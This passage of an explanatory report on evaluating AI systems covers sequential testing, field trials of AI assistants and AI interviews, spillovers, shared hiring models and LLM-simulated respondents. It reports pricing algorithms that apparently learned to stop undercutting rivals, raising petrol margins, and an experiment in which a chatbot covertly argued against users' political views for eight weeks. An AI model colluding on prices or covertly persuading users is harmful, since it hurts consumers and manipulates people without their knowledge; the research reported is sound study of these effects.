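A long test on a few users can do more damage than a short test on many. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a change cuts LinkedIn's revenue by 1%. Testing it on 50% of users for two days would reveal the problem, while testing it on 10% for two weeks would miss it and lose more money. This argument works for lost revenue, which a company can add up and absorb, but it is weaker for serious harm to individuals, where exposing fewer people at a time may be worth the delay.

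### Why repeated checking misleads

A staged rollout invites managers to look at the results every day and act as soon as a difference becomes "significant". But random differences rise and fall as data come in, and each look is another opportunity to catch one at a peak. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated the chance of at least one false alarm when two treatments are equally good and researchers test at the 5% level each time:

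| Number of looks | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |

Five separate experiments would give a 23% chance of a false alarm. Checking one experiment five times gives a lower chance because each check includes the data from the earlier ones.

Sequential tests correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. For five equally spaced looks, Pocock lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0158, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. He applied this to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth look, tumours had responded in 53% of patients on one combination and 34% on the other, with a p-value of about 0.04. The difference would have been significant in an ordinary test, but Pocock called the result interesting but inconclusive.

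*Group sequential analysis of marked point processes* summarises a design by O'Brien and Fleming that sets a very high threshold for stopping at first and lowers it later. If the data are checked five times, the difference must exceed 4.56 standard errors at the first check but only 2.04 at the last, close to the usual 1.96. This makes it hard to stop early because of a fluke, but also because of a moderate harm.

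Both designs require a plan for the number of looks, while a company's dashboard may update every minute. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) proposes p-values that remain correct however often someone checks. The idea resembles a bet. Imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets on each new result at odds that are fair if the two versions are equally good. If they are, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches £20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting lasts. The company calculates the equivalent of the gambler's money,

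M = P(data so far, if there is a difference) / P(data so far, if there is none),

where the top line averages over differences of many sizes. It declares a difference only when M reaches 20.

*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) tested such a method on simulated data with no real effect, checking after every 10 respondents from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary tests produced far too many false positives, while the corrected method kept the false positive rate below 5%. The corrected test needs more data than a single test at a planned end date, but companies seem willing to accept this. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial service from Adobe that works this way.

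A false alarm on a guardrail and a missed harm have different consequences. A false alarm may only delay a product by a week, so a lender could reasonably stop a rollout on weak evidence of harm. But if the lender checks every day whether the data rule out harm, and expands the rollout the first time they seem to, it will too often declare a harmful model safe.

### An AI assistant in customer support

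*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) uses one company's staged rollout to measure the effects of an AI assistant, although the rollout order was not random. A large American business software company gave customer-support agents a GPT-based assistant that suggested replies during chats. Most of the rollout took place in late 2020 and early 2021. The data cover 3 million chats by 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 received the assistant.

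Agents had to attend a three-hour training session before getting the assistant, and only two people ran the sessions. Managers decided when each agent went, and tried to send teammates to different sessions so that customers would not have to wait. Teammates therefore got the assistant at different times, which let the researchers compare them.

Comparing agents who had the assistant with those who never got it would have overstated its effect. Agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 problems an hour and the others resolved 1.7, but the first group had already resolved 2.0 an hour before getting it. The researchers estimated a gain of 24% when they allowed only for month and location. The estimate fell to 15%, or 0.30 problems an hour, when they also compared each agent with his or her own past and allowed for growing experience.

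Managers might still have favoured agents who were about to improve. To check this, the researchers used the date each agent's team began, which depended less on the individual, and found a larger gain of 0.55 problems an hour. The company had also run a randomised pilot with about 50 workers, but the researchers had no record of who was in the control group, so they compared the 22 workers they could identify as treated with other colleagues and found similar gains. The evidence that the assistant raised productivity is strong, but the exact size of the gain is less certain than the 15% figure suggests.

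The effect also varied widely with workers' skill. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more problems an hour. The most skilled fifth resolved no more than before, and their resolution rates and customer ratings fell slightly. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, also found signs that an AI assistant disrupts the work of top agents.

### AI job interviews

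*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) had the advantage of random assignment. PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company, was hiring customer-service staff in the Philippines for large American and European clients. Between March and June 2025, it randomly divided 67,056 eligible applications into three groups. It assigned 40,103 applicants to an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter, and it let the remaining 13,396 choose between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision.

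In the AI group, 9.73% of applicants received an offer, compared with 8.70% in the human group. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. Among people who accepted an offer, those in the AI group were 6% more likely to last the month, so the extra hires do not seem to have been mistakes. Yet 48% of PSG's recruiters had predicted lower retention, and only 13% had predicted higher.

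The trial has weaknesses. Recruiters knew who had conducted each interview, so they may have judged the AI's interviews differently from their own. One month is a short time in an industry where up to 60% of workers may leave each year. Reports of gender discrimination were less common in the AI group (3.3% against 6.0%), but they come from a survey that only 14% of the invited applicants completed. The AI had technical problems in 7% of interviews, and 5% of applicants ended the call because they did not want to talk to a machine. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, recruiters also took about twice as long to review an AI interview.

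In a revision of *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that hired workers' productivity did not decline. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, cautions that the productivity records do not cover all hires.

### Applicants who drop out

Two more hiring experiments show how an AI interview can help an employer while discouraging applicants. In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2026) studied a junior software engineering job that attracted 34,493 applicants. Of these, 25,536 were randomly invited to a 30–40 minute AI interview, and the rest followed the usual process. Recruiters shortlisted 35 people from each group for an interview with a manager who did not know which group they came from. About 54% of the AI group's finalists passed, compared with 34% of the others. With so few finalists,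 the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.149), although the result was stronger after adjusting for the candidates' characteristics.

Three-quarters of the invited applicants did not complete the AI interview. The 6,403 who completed it were competing for 35 places on a shortlist. Together they spent between 3,200 and 4,300 hours on the interview, time that cost the employer nothing.

*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs. Requiring applicants to record answers on a website, with no interviewer present, reduced the share who continued with their application by 45 percentage points compared with having no interview. A live online interview reduced it by 17 points. Women were 5.1 points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview. Yet the AI tool that scored the recordings rated women higher than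 human recruiters did, and the share of women on its shortlists was over 10 percentage points higher. An employer that checked only the scores would conclude that the system helped women, because it would not see how many had dropped out before being scored.

### What a firm's results leave out

The four studies followed different people:

| Study | Whose outcomes it recorded | What it could not show |
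|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | The company's agents and the customers they served | Wages, hiring, or jobs at other companies |
| Jabarian and Henkel | Applicants up to the hiring decision, and hires for a month | What rejected applicants did next, or effects on rival recruiters |
| Aka and colleagues | Finalists, plus 3,641 applicants' new jobs after five months | Performance in the job |
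| Avery and colleagues | Applicants' decisions to continue, and their careers a year later | Effects on people who had not applied |

Measuring the customer-support agents' output doesn't show what happened to employment. If each agent resolves 15% more problems an hour, the company could serve the same customers with 13% fewer agents, or keep them all and serve more customers. It could also win business from a rival, which would affect the rival's agents and customers.

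The interview trial shows how a firm's gain can differ from society's. Per 10,000 applicants, PSG made 973 offers with AI interviews and 870 without, a difference of 103. Its applicants often apply to several recruiters at once. Suppose all 103 accepted, but 60 of them would otherwise have found similar work through a rival. Only 43 more people would then be in work, unless the rivals filled those 60 places with people who had no other job. PSG could not learn from its own records how many of its recruits would have found work elsewhere or whether rivals filled the places.

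Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model, based on the same trial, in which applicants choose between a human and an AI interviewer. In the model, firms treat that choice as information about ability. They hire more accurately as a result, but weaker applicants do worse than if the interviewer had been assigned at random. The harm is predicted rather than observed, but the model separates firms' gains from applicants' gains, which a retention figure cannot do.

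Firms understandably measure their own results, since they pay for the test, already hold the data and can act on what they find. Following rejected applicants would mean keeping personal data about people who have no further dealings with the firm, and proof of harm to them could be used in a lawsuit. Even academic trials often don't follow rejected applicants. *AI Integration in Hiring* (Ali, 2026), a registered trial, will randomise AI training for applicants and AI-assisted screening of their CVs, then measure recruitment and employee performance, but performance data exist only for people who get a job.

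To measure the rest, outside researchers would need a list of everyone, including the people the firm rejected, that shows which version each person was assigned to and when. They could link this list to tax, employment or credit records. A national statistics office could do the linking so that neither the firm nor the researchers saw people's private records. Avery and colleagues used LinkedIn profiles instead, which is cheaper but would work less well for cleaners than for programmers.

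Measuring effects that span several companies requires data from many employers. Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* reports that researchers with access to one hiring vendor's records found that some applicants were rejected everywhere they applied, and that this happened more often than it would have if the decisions were independent.

Such access now usually requires the company's consent, and a company that expects an embarrassing result has little reason to give it. A regulator could require firms to share assignment records for high-stakes systems and to keep a randomly chosen group on the old process until slower effects appear. It would have to do this before the rollout starts, because nobody can recreate a random comparison group after everyone has switched.

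## Which effects appear only when a system is widely used?

A small trial measures a system's effects while almost everyone around its users carries on as before. Wide use changes how those other people act, so even a perfectly randomised trial with many cases can give a wrong estimate of the effects of wide use. The system may help or harm people outside the trial, and competitors may behave differently once they all have it. The test sites may also be unlike other places, enthusiasm for a new tool may fade, and some effects take years to appear.

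### When one person's gain is another's loss

A standard trial assumes that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome. Write d₁, d₂, …, dₙ for the treatments of n people, where 1 means with the system and 0 means without it. Person i's outcome could depend on the whole list, but the trial assumes that

Yᵢ(d₁, d₂, …, dₙ) = Yᵢ(dᵢ).

Statisticians use the term "no interference" for the assumption that one person's use of a system does not affect other people's outcomes. The assumption is reasonable for software that comments on essays, since one student's feedback hardly changes another student's writing, but it fails when people compete for something scarce.

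Suppose 1,000 people in a town are looking for work, employers have 500 jobs, and a new job-matching tool gives its users an advantage over everyone else:

| Share of people with the tool | Chance of a job with it | Chance of a job without it | People in work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 50% | 500 |
| 10% | 68% | 48% | 500 |
| 50% | 60% | 40% | 500 |
| 90% | 52% | 32% | 500 |
| 100% | 50% | – | 500 |

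Suppose 1,000 people compete for a fixed number of jobs, and an AI tool helps its users get them. A trial that gave the tool to 10%, 50% or 90% of these people would find that it raised the chance of getting a job by 20 percentage points. But the tool adds no jobs, so its users gain at the expense of everyone else. When 100 people have it, their chances rise by 18 points and those of the other 900 fall by 2. When 900 people have it, their chances rise by only 2 points, and the other 100 lose 18 points that they could recover only by using the tool too.

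The number of jobs isn't completely fixed. Better matching of workers to jobs may fill vacancies that would have stayed open, or encourage employers to create new jobs. A trial within one town can't show how much of the gain comes at other people's expense, because the trial's two groups compete for the same jobs.

In *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, Crepon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) measured spillovers, which are effects on people who do not receive a programme themselves. They studied a French programme in which private agencies gave intensive counselling to young graduates looking for work. They first randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of jobseekers to be offered counselling: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Within each area, they then randomly chose who would get the offer. This let them compare people without the offer in areas that had the programme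 with people in areas that did not. Any difference between the two groups is a spillover. The programme did not use AI, but the same design would suit a job-matching tool.

In J-PAL's *Counseling and Job Placement for Young Graduate Job Seekers in France*, jobseekers offered counselling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have found long-term work after eight months than those in the same area who were not offered it. But those not offered it were 2.1 points less likely to have found such work than jobseekers in areas with no programme. The offer therefore improved a jobseeker's chances by only about 0.4 points compared with having no programme, which is too little to distinguish from zero. In the most competitive job markets, jobseekers without the offer were 7.7 points worse off. After a year, the advantage of those with the offer had disappeared.

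Researchers running an ordinary trial would have reported the 2.5-point difference and recommended expanding the programme. The French design avoids this mistake, but it requires many separate labour markets and detects displacement only among the people studied. For example, it would not detect a counselled graduate taking a job from an older worker or from someone in the next town.

### When rivals adopt the same software

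Competition between firms can also change once all of them have a system. The clearest evidence comes from software that sets prices. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) studied petrol stations in Germany, where such software became widely available in 2017. They had prices for every German station from 2016 to 2018, and looked at margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices.

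In places with two stations, margins did not change when only one of them adopted the software. When both did, margins rose by about 38%, or 3.2 cents a litre, compared with places where neither had it. Margins did not change significantly when a station with no local competitor adopted it. This suggests that the software raised margins by weakening competition, since better demand forecasts should have helped a lone station too.

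The rise began only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. By then, a station using it was more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, which leaves the rival little to gain from cutting. The researchers think the algorithms learned to avoid undercutting each other. Neither a trial at one station in each place nor a six-month trial at both would have detected the rise.

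The pattern is more certain than its size. An earlier draft by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) put the rise at 28%. The published version (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern and extends it to places with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted. The researchers had to infer which stations used the software by looking for those whose pricing changed abruptly in at least two of three ways within a few weeks, such as more price changes a day and faster responses to rivals. To allow for differences between stations that adopted and those that did not, they relied on how widely each station's brand had adopted. If a brand changed its pricing strategy in the same months for other reasons, this method could attribute the effect of that change to the software.

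### When many employers use one screening model

Suppose ten firms are hiring, and each wrongly rejects a suitable candidate 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.2¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 million. If they all use the same model, the chance is 20%, because the model makes the same mistake ten times. In both cases she receives two wrongful rejections on average, and a firm that audits its own hiring will find a 20% error rate.

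Real screening systems fall between these extremes. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that shared a vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a model used the results to recommend them or not. On average, the models did not recommend 42% of applications, and employers usually reject such applicants without further consideration. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendations, as did 4% of those who applied for ten. If 42% of applicants had been turned down independently for each position, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%.

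Very few people applied to different employers that used the same model, but the vendor's different models reused the same game results for up to 330 days. Some of the excess may also reflect real differences between applicants, because someone poorly suited to most of the jobs will get more rejections than chance predicts. The researchers point to an earlier experiment in which invented applicants applied to 108 large American firms, and rejection by every firm was about as common as it would be if the firms had decided independently. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the experimenters had made the invented applicants about equally attractive, which gave employers fewer reasons to agree on whom to reject.

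The vendor also scored 939 of the applicants with 495 of its models. At least 52 models recommended each applicant, so none was unsuitable for everything. But each applicant would have had to submit about 25 applications to reduce the risk that all of them would be rejected to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

The same people may be rejected everywhere even if firms buy their AI systems from different suppliers. *Picking on the Same Person*, by Bommasani (2022), reports that models trained on the same data tend to fail the same people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated firms that each picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen applicants independently of each other, 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have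 got none.

Sharing a hiring model does not necessarily leave more people without work. Hedden and Raghavan (2026, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*) point out that if 100 people compete for 90 jobs, 10 will be left without one however the firms rank them, so the model changes who goes without a job but not how many people do. Even when firms share a model, the runner-up at one may be the top remaining candidate at the next. They add that bias may be easier to find and correct in one shared model than in many different ones.

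This is a good answer to the claim that shared models cause unemployment, but it depends on the number of places being fixed. A lender can approve every applicant who seems likely to repay, so a shared error there can deny credit to someone without freeing a loan for anyone else. Even in hiring, a shared model may reject the same people each time, whereas someone rejected by firms that judge independently has a fresh chance next month. This matters because a long spell of unemployment generally does more damage than a short one.

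A shared model can also lead to worse hires. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, analysed two firms that hire one person each, in random order. Both can use the same algorithm, which is more accurate than either firm's own recruiter. Here is an invented example of what can happen:

| What both firms use | Success rate of the first hire | Success rate of the second hire | Average |
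|---|---|---|---|
| Their own recruiters | 70% | 69% | 69.5% |
| The shared algorithm | 74% | 64% | 69% |

When two firms use the same hiring algorithm, the firm that hires first benefits from its accuracy. The second has to take the next name on the same list, whereas a recruiter would have given it an independent opinion. Both firms would do better if neither used the algorithm, but neither gains by giving it up alone. Suppose each firm is equally likely to hire first, and each succeeds 69% of the time on average when both use the algorithm. A firm that went back to its recruiter would succeed 70% of the time when it hired first but only 67% when it hired second, because its rival would already have used the algorithm to hire a strong candidate. Its average would fall to 68.5%, so both firms keep the algorithm. A trial at one firm would miss this problem, because the algorithm does help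 a firm whose rival still relies on a recruiter.

The theorem shows only that this can happen. A sufficiently accurate algorithm would outperform the recruiters even if both firms used it. Hedden and Raghavan accept that independent judgements contain more information than one repeated judgement. They suggest combining many algorithms into one, but doubt whether this is practical.

### When everyone has an AI agent

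People increasingly delegate tasks to AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to act for them. An agent that serves one person well may do badly when everyone else has one too. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this in four simulated settings where people had to share a resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. In some runs one agent served everyone, and in others each person had their own.

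Separate agents produced worse results for the group in all four settings. When researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs, a single agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% if they could message one another and 7% if they could not. Larger groups also left more of the work undone. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen.

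In the clinic, every appointment was taken, so an urgent patient could get one only if an agent moved somebody else's. Success meant booking the urgent patient in time and finding the other patient a new slot. A single Opus 5 agent succeeded in 84% of cases and separate agents in 71%. The researchers then told the separate agents not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on information from relatives, and to book before ending a call. This raised their success rate to 95%, higher than the single agent's.

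The study compared two ways of organising agents, not the effects of having few agents or many. It also had no human receptionist for comparison, so it can't show whether patients would be worse off than they are now. But a developer who tested each agent with one user and no competition would not see these failures.

### When small tests exaggerate

A small test can also make an effect look larger than it will be. Suppose a benefits agency tries a system in 10 of its 100 offices, all run by managers who volunteered. Wrongful refusals fall by 3 percentage points there, but would fall by only 0.5 points in the other 90. The average fall across the agency would be 0.75 points, a quarter of the pilot's figure. The agency could avoid this by choosing the test offices at random from all 100. It should also check whether the effect fades as the novelty wears off.

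Test conditions can differ from ordinary use even when the participants are typical. In many experiments on political persuasion by chatbots, researchers pay people to discuss an issue with a chatbot that argues for one side. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) compared this with everyday use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot and, after four weeks, randomly divided them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation on the issue.

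Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a basic income by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). The open conversation moved it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9). On a more sensitive scale based on three questions, the effect was 0.034 standard deviations for covert persuasion and 0.36 for the open conversation.

The effect of a message in ordinary use is roughly

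(share of people it reaches) × (effect on those it reaches).

A paid conversation sets the first term close to 1. In the covert group, 40% of people never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to make it come up more often. The estimated effect on those who received the covert arguments was 0.068, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert remarks were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. Timing may also explain part of the gap, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards.

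This is strong evidence that survey experiments overstate how well a chatbot can persuade people covertly, but it does not cover every kind of wide use. The researchers gave the chatbot restrained instructions and did not train it to persuade. A company could try harder to persuade people, though users in the trial noticed even this mild version and were less willing to recommend the chatbot. If a chatbot argued the same way to millions of people, they might repeat its arguments to one another, which a trial of scattered volunteers can't measure. Velez and colleagues note that even a small effect could matter in a close election.

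### The dispute over young workers' jobs

Once a system is widely used, its full effects can appear, but there may be no unaffected group left for comparison. New Jersey introduced a risk score for defendants across the state in 2017, and pretrial detention fell. Liu and colleagues caution that it is hard to separate the effects of such tools from those of wider reforms by prosecutors.

Economists face the same problem when they ask whether AI is reducing employment among young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread loss of jobs. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. According to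 a policy brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, other researchers found similar effects on the hiring of young, exposed workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022.

Evidence from other countries is less clear. France's central bank reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI was behind a decline in youth hiring in Canada, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

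These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure different things. A firm can hire fewer young people without reducing its workforce if fewer of its existing staff leave. The American figure also measures the gap between two groups, not the number of jobs lost. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed occupations and 100 in less exposed ones, and 10 move from the first group to the second. Exposed employment is then 18% lower than if it had kept pace with the other group (90 compared with 110), although all 200 people still have jobs. The gap exaggerates the loss because AI has also enlarged the comparison group.

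The main disagreement is over the cause. The decline began in 2022, so it could be due to the release of ChatGPT that November, but also to that year's rise in interest rates and the end of a hiring boom in technology. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations held steady, which is evidence against a general slump, though firms that want to save money often stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone. An experiment like the French one, with access to AI varied at random between labour markets, could have separated these explanations. But companies released chatbots to most of the world at about the same time, so economists had no comparable labour market that AI had not reached.

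## Can simulated people and economies predict the effects?

A simulation can run the same population with and without a decision system, which the economists studying young workers' jobs could not do in reality. Simulations are good at predicting who gains or loses money under a new benefit rule, and language models can often predict which of several messages will have the bigger effect on opinions. Both are much less reliable at predicting what people will do, and there is little evidence that they can predict effects on a whole society.

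Suppose a benefits agency wants to replace the income limit for its housing benefit with an eligibility score from 0 to 100. The score depends on income, rent, family size and savings, and households with at least 60 points get the benefit. Applicants have to upload bank statements to prove their savings. The agency could simulate this change with a tax-and-benefit model, an agent-based model or a language model.

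### Applying the new rule to real households

A tax-and-benefit model needs a survey of real households and a program that contains the old and new rules. The program works out what each household in the survey would get under both. EUROMOD, which the European Commission maintains, does this for every country in the European Union. If household i has characteristics xᵢ and stands for wᵢ households in the population, the change in spending is

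Σ wᵢ × [B₁(xᵢ) − B₀(xᵢ)],

where B₀ and B₁ are the benefit under the old and new rules. Suppose the survey covers 20,000 households and each stands for 500. If 300 of them would lose an average of £80 a month and 200 would gain an average of £60, the score would leave 150,000 households worse off and 100,000 better off, and save £6 million a month.

This is the most dependable of the three methods because most of it is arithmetic. But the simplest version assumes that every entitled household applies and that nobody changes their behaviour. Modellers can adjust for people who don't apply by using past application rates, though these come from a benefit that did not ask for bank statements. The survey also has to contain the data the score uses. Household surveys usually cover rent and family size, but a score that used past claims would be hard to reproduce. Effects on small groups are also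 hard to measure. If the new rule caused severe hardship for 1 household in 2,000, the survey would include only about ten such households.

### Letting simple actors react to each other

An agent-based model represents each household, caseworker or landlord as a simple actor that follows rules, and simulates their interactions over many steps. It can therefore include the spillovers and market adjustments that small trials miss. It needs a starting population, a map of who influences whom, and rules for how each actor reacts.

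Small changes to those rules can transform the result. Suppose 100 households in a neighbourhood are entitled to the benefit, and one gives up because of the bank statements. A second will give up once one other household has, a third once two have, and so on up to the last, which will give up once 99 have. All 100 end up giving up. But if the second household waits until two others have given up, only the first gives up. The average number of others that must give up first is 49.5 in the first case and 49.51 in the second, a difference that no survey would detect. The sociologist Mark Granovetter made this point about riots in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978).

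An agent-based model can thus show an agency that applications might collapse, but researchers can't use it to estimate how likely this is unless they know the rules very precisely. Modellers often pick rules that reproduce past data, but several sets of rules may fit that data equally well and still lead to different predictions about a new policy.

### Using language models as claimants

Researchers can use a language model to simulate people instead of writing the rules themselves. They describe a person to the model, such as a 34-year-old single mother who rents a flat and works part-time, and ask whether she would still apply if she had to upload bank statements. They repeat this for thousands of descriptions and compare the answers with and without the new requirement. The description can be a few demographic facts or the transcript of a long interview.

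Language models can also act as members of a simulated society. *Generative Agents* (2023) describes Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants had memories and made plans. The researchers asked 100 people to compare how believable the inhabitants' answers were. *S²-MAS* (2026) offers 500 million simulated people and describes households with 36 facts from real surveys, so it needs much the same data as a tax-and-benefit model. An agency could announce the new score to such a population and count the resulting applications. But a believable answer may still be wrong, so researchers have to compare simulated people with real ones.

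### Matching people's survey answers

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, made one of the most thorough comparisons. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. Participants also completed surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 then answered in each person's place. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, it matched people's answers this often:

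| Basis for the answer | Matches |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

When the model had rich information about a person, it came fairly close to predicting their answers as reliably as they repeated them. It did little better than guessing the most common answer for everyone when it had only demographic facts, which are often all an agency has.

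Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got worse results. They built a "digital twin" of each participant from answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 further studies, with 164 outcomes, on both the people and their twins. The average correlation between a person's answer and the twin's was 0.20. For estimating a group's average answer, the twins were about as accurate as a survey of ten people. The main tests used GPT-4.1, and newer models did not do much better. Many of the studies were new, whereas Park and colleagues tested standard survey questions, which may explain part of the difference.

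The twins' answers also varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. This matters for the eligibility score because the people it harms may be unusual, such as those with no bank account, and a simulation could get the average right without including anyone like them. The twins were also more accepting of algorithmic hiring than the people they represented, so an employer that used them to forecast reactions to hiring software would probably overestimate how readily people would accept it.

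Simulated opinion polls are also less accurate on novel questions. In Morris, Leff and Enns's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, a simulated poll came within 2.1 percentage points of a real one on approval of President Trump, but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Questions about a new eligibility score would be more like the latter. Verasight, which published the study, sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the result.

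### Errors by group

Simulations can be least accurate for the people a benefits agency most needs to understand. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading language models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Their answers for specific groups were less accurate than using the survey's average answer for every group. On some questions, the models also missed real differences in access to services.

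A system designed for the task can do slightly better than the national average. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measured the share of answers that would have to change for the predicted distribution to match the real one. This was 4.5% for its simulation, 5.1% for a statistical model based on demographics and 5.6% for the national average. The questions were new but came from survey families that the system had seen in training. On wholly new questions, two general-purpose Claude models did better than the system.

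The groups simulated least accurately vary between studies. In the Pew Research Center report *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) found especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. In the experiments described below, GPT-4 was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican participants. Park and colleagues found that using interviews and surveys together shrank the accuracy gap between political groups from 7.9 to 5.2 points, no larger than the gap in people's own consistency. But using interviews alone widened the gap between racial groups by 1.8 points. An agency therefore has to check each simulation against real people from the groups its policy affects.

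### Predicting the results of survey experiments

Most policy decisions require an estimate of what a change would do, which differs from predicting people's answers under existing conditions. Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments, which had involved almost 120,000 people, and compared the simulated treatment effects with the real ones. The correlation was between about 0.85 and 0.94, according to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026). The economist Steve Bickley notes in a commentary that GPT-4 ranked treatments well but predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones.

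The correlation might be high because the model had read about the experiments during training. Hewitt and colleagues checked this with studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, and the correlation remained high. This largely addresses the concern for their experiments, but the problem can still occur elsewhere. In Peng and colleagues' study, digital twins strongly tended to stick with a default option in a classic experiment but not in a new one.

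A correlation across many experiments can also overstate how well a model ranks the options in a single decision, because some kinds of experiment have larger effects than others. Hewitt and colleagues found lower correlations, about as high as those of pooled expert forecasts, in a second set of 15 large studies that each compared many treatments.

Simulations misjudge effects by different amounts and in different directions, so dividing every predicted effect by two would not correct the sizes. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, simulations based on demographics typically exaggerated effects by a factor of 8.2, and those based on interviews and surveys by a factor of 4.9. Persson (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, found that a language model's raw output underestimated effects in real tests of news headlines, recovering only 39% of the human effect. Adjusting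 the output with data from real people closed the gap, but this requires collecting that data first.

### Predicting what people do

The evidence is weaker for behaviour. In Park and colleagues' economic games, where choices had real financial consequences, no simulation predicted people's choices better than the sample average, not even those based on two-hour interviews.

In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) tested three language models on data from an experiment that tried 11 ways of changing climate beliefs, support for climate policies and environmental action among 59,508 people in 62 countries. The models predicted individual answers about as accurately as simple regressions did, but their errors in predicting the effects of the treatments averaged about 9 percentage points, roughly twice those of the regressions. One model's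 simulated people also acted much more in line with their beliefs than real people did (a correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.11). Similarly, a simulated claimant who approves of the eligibility score may be more likely than a real one to complete the form.

Small changes to the prompt greatly changed the results. When Li and Ji added examples from similar respondents, the simulated answers became more realistic, but one model's error in predicting effects on action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 percentage points. A prompt based on a psychological theory usually made the predicted effects more accurate. An agency with no trial results would probably have chosen the prompt with examples because its answers looked more like real ones. Newer models may make smaller errors than the small, older ones Li and Ji used, but it would still be risky to choose a simulation by its realism.

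*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) comes closest to testing a public policy. It examined whether models could reproduce the results of two field experiments that had raised COVID-19 vaccination in Ghana and Sweden. The treatments ranged from information to cash payments. The study tested models as released and models trained further on related trials and surveys, a pilot of the same trial, or both. None reproduced how the treatments had changed behaviour. This is strong evidence against replacing a pilot of the eligibility score with simulated claimants, although two trials can't rule out success elsewhere.

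### When a policy changes the behaviour behind the forecast

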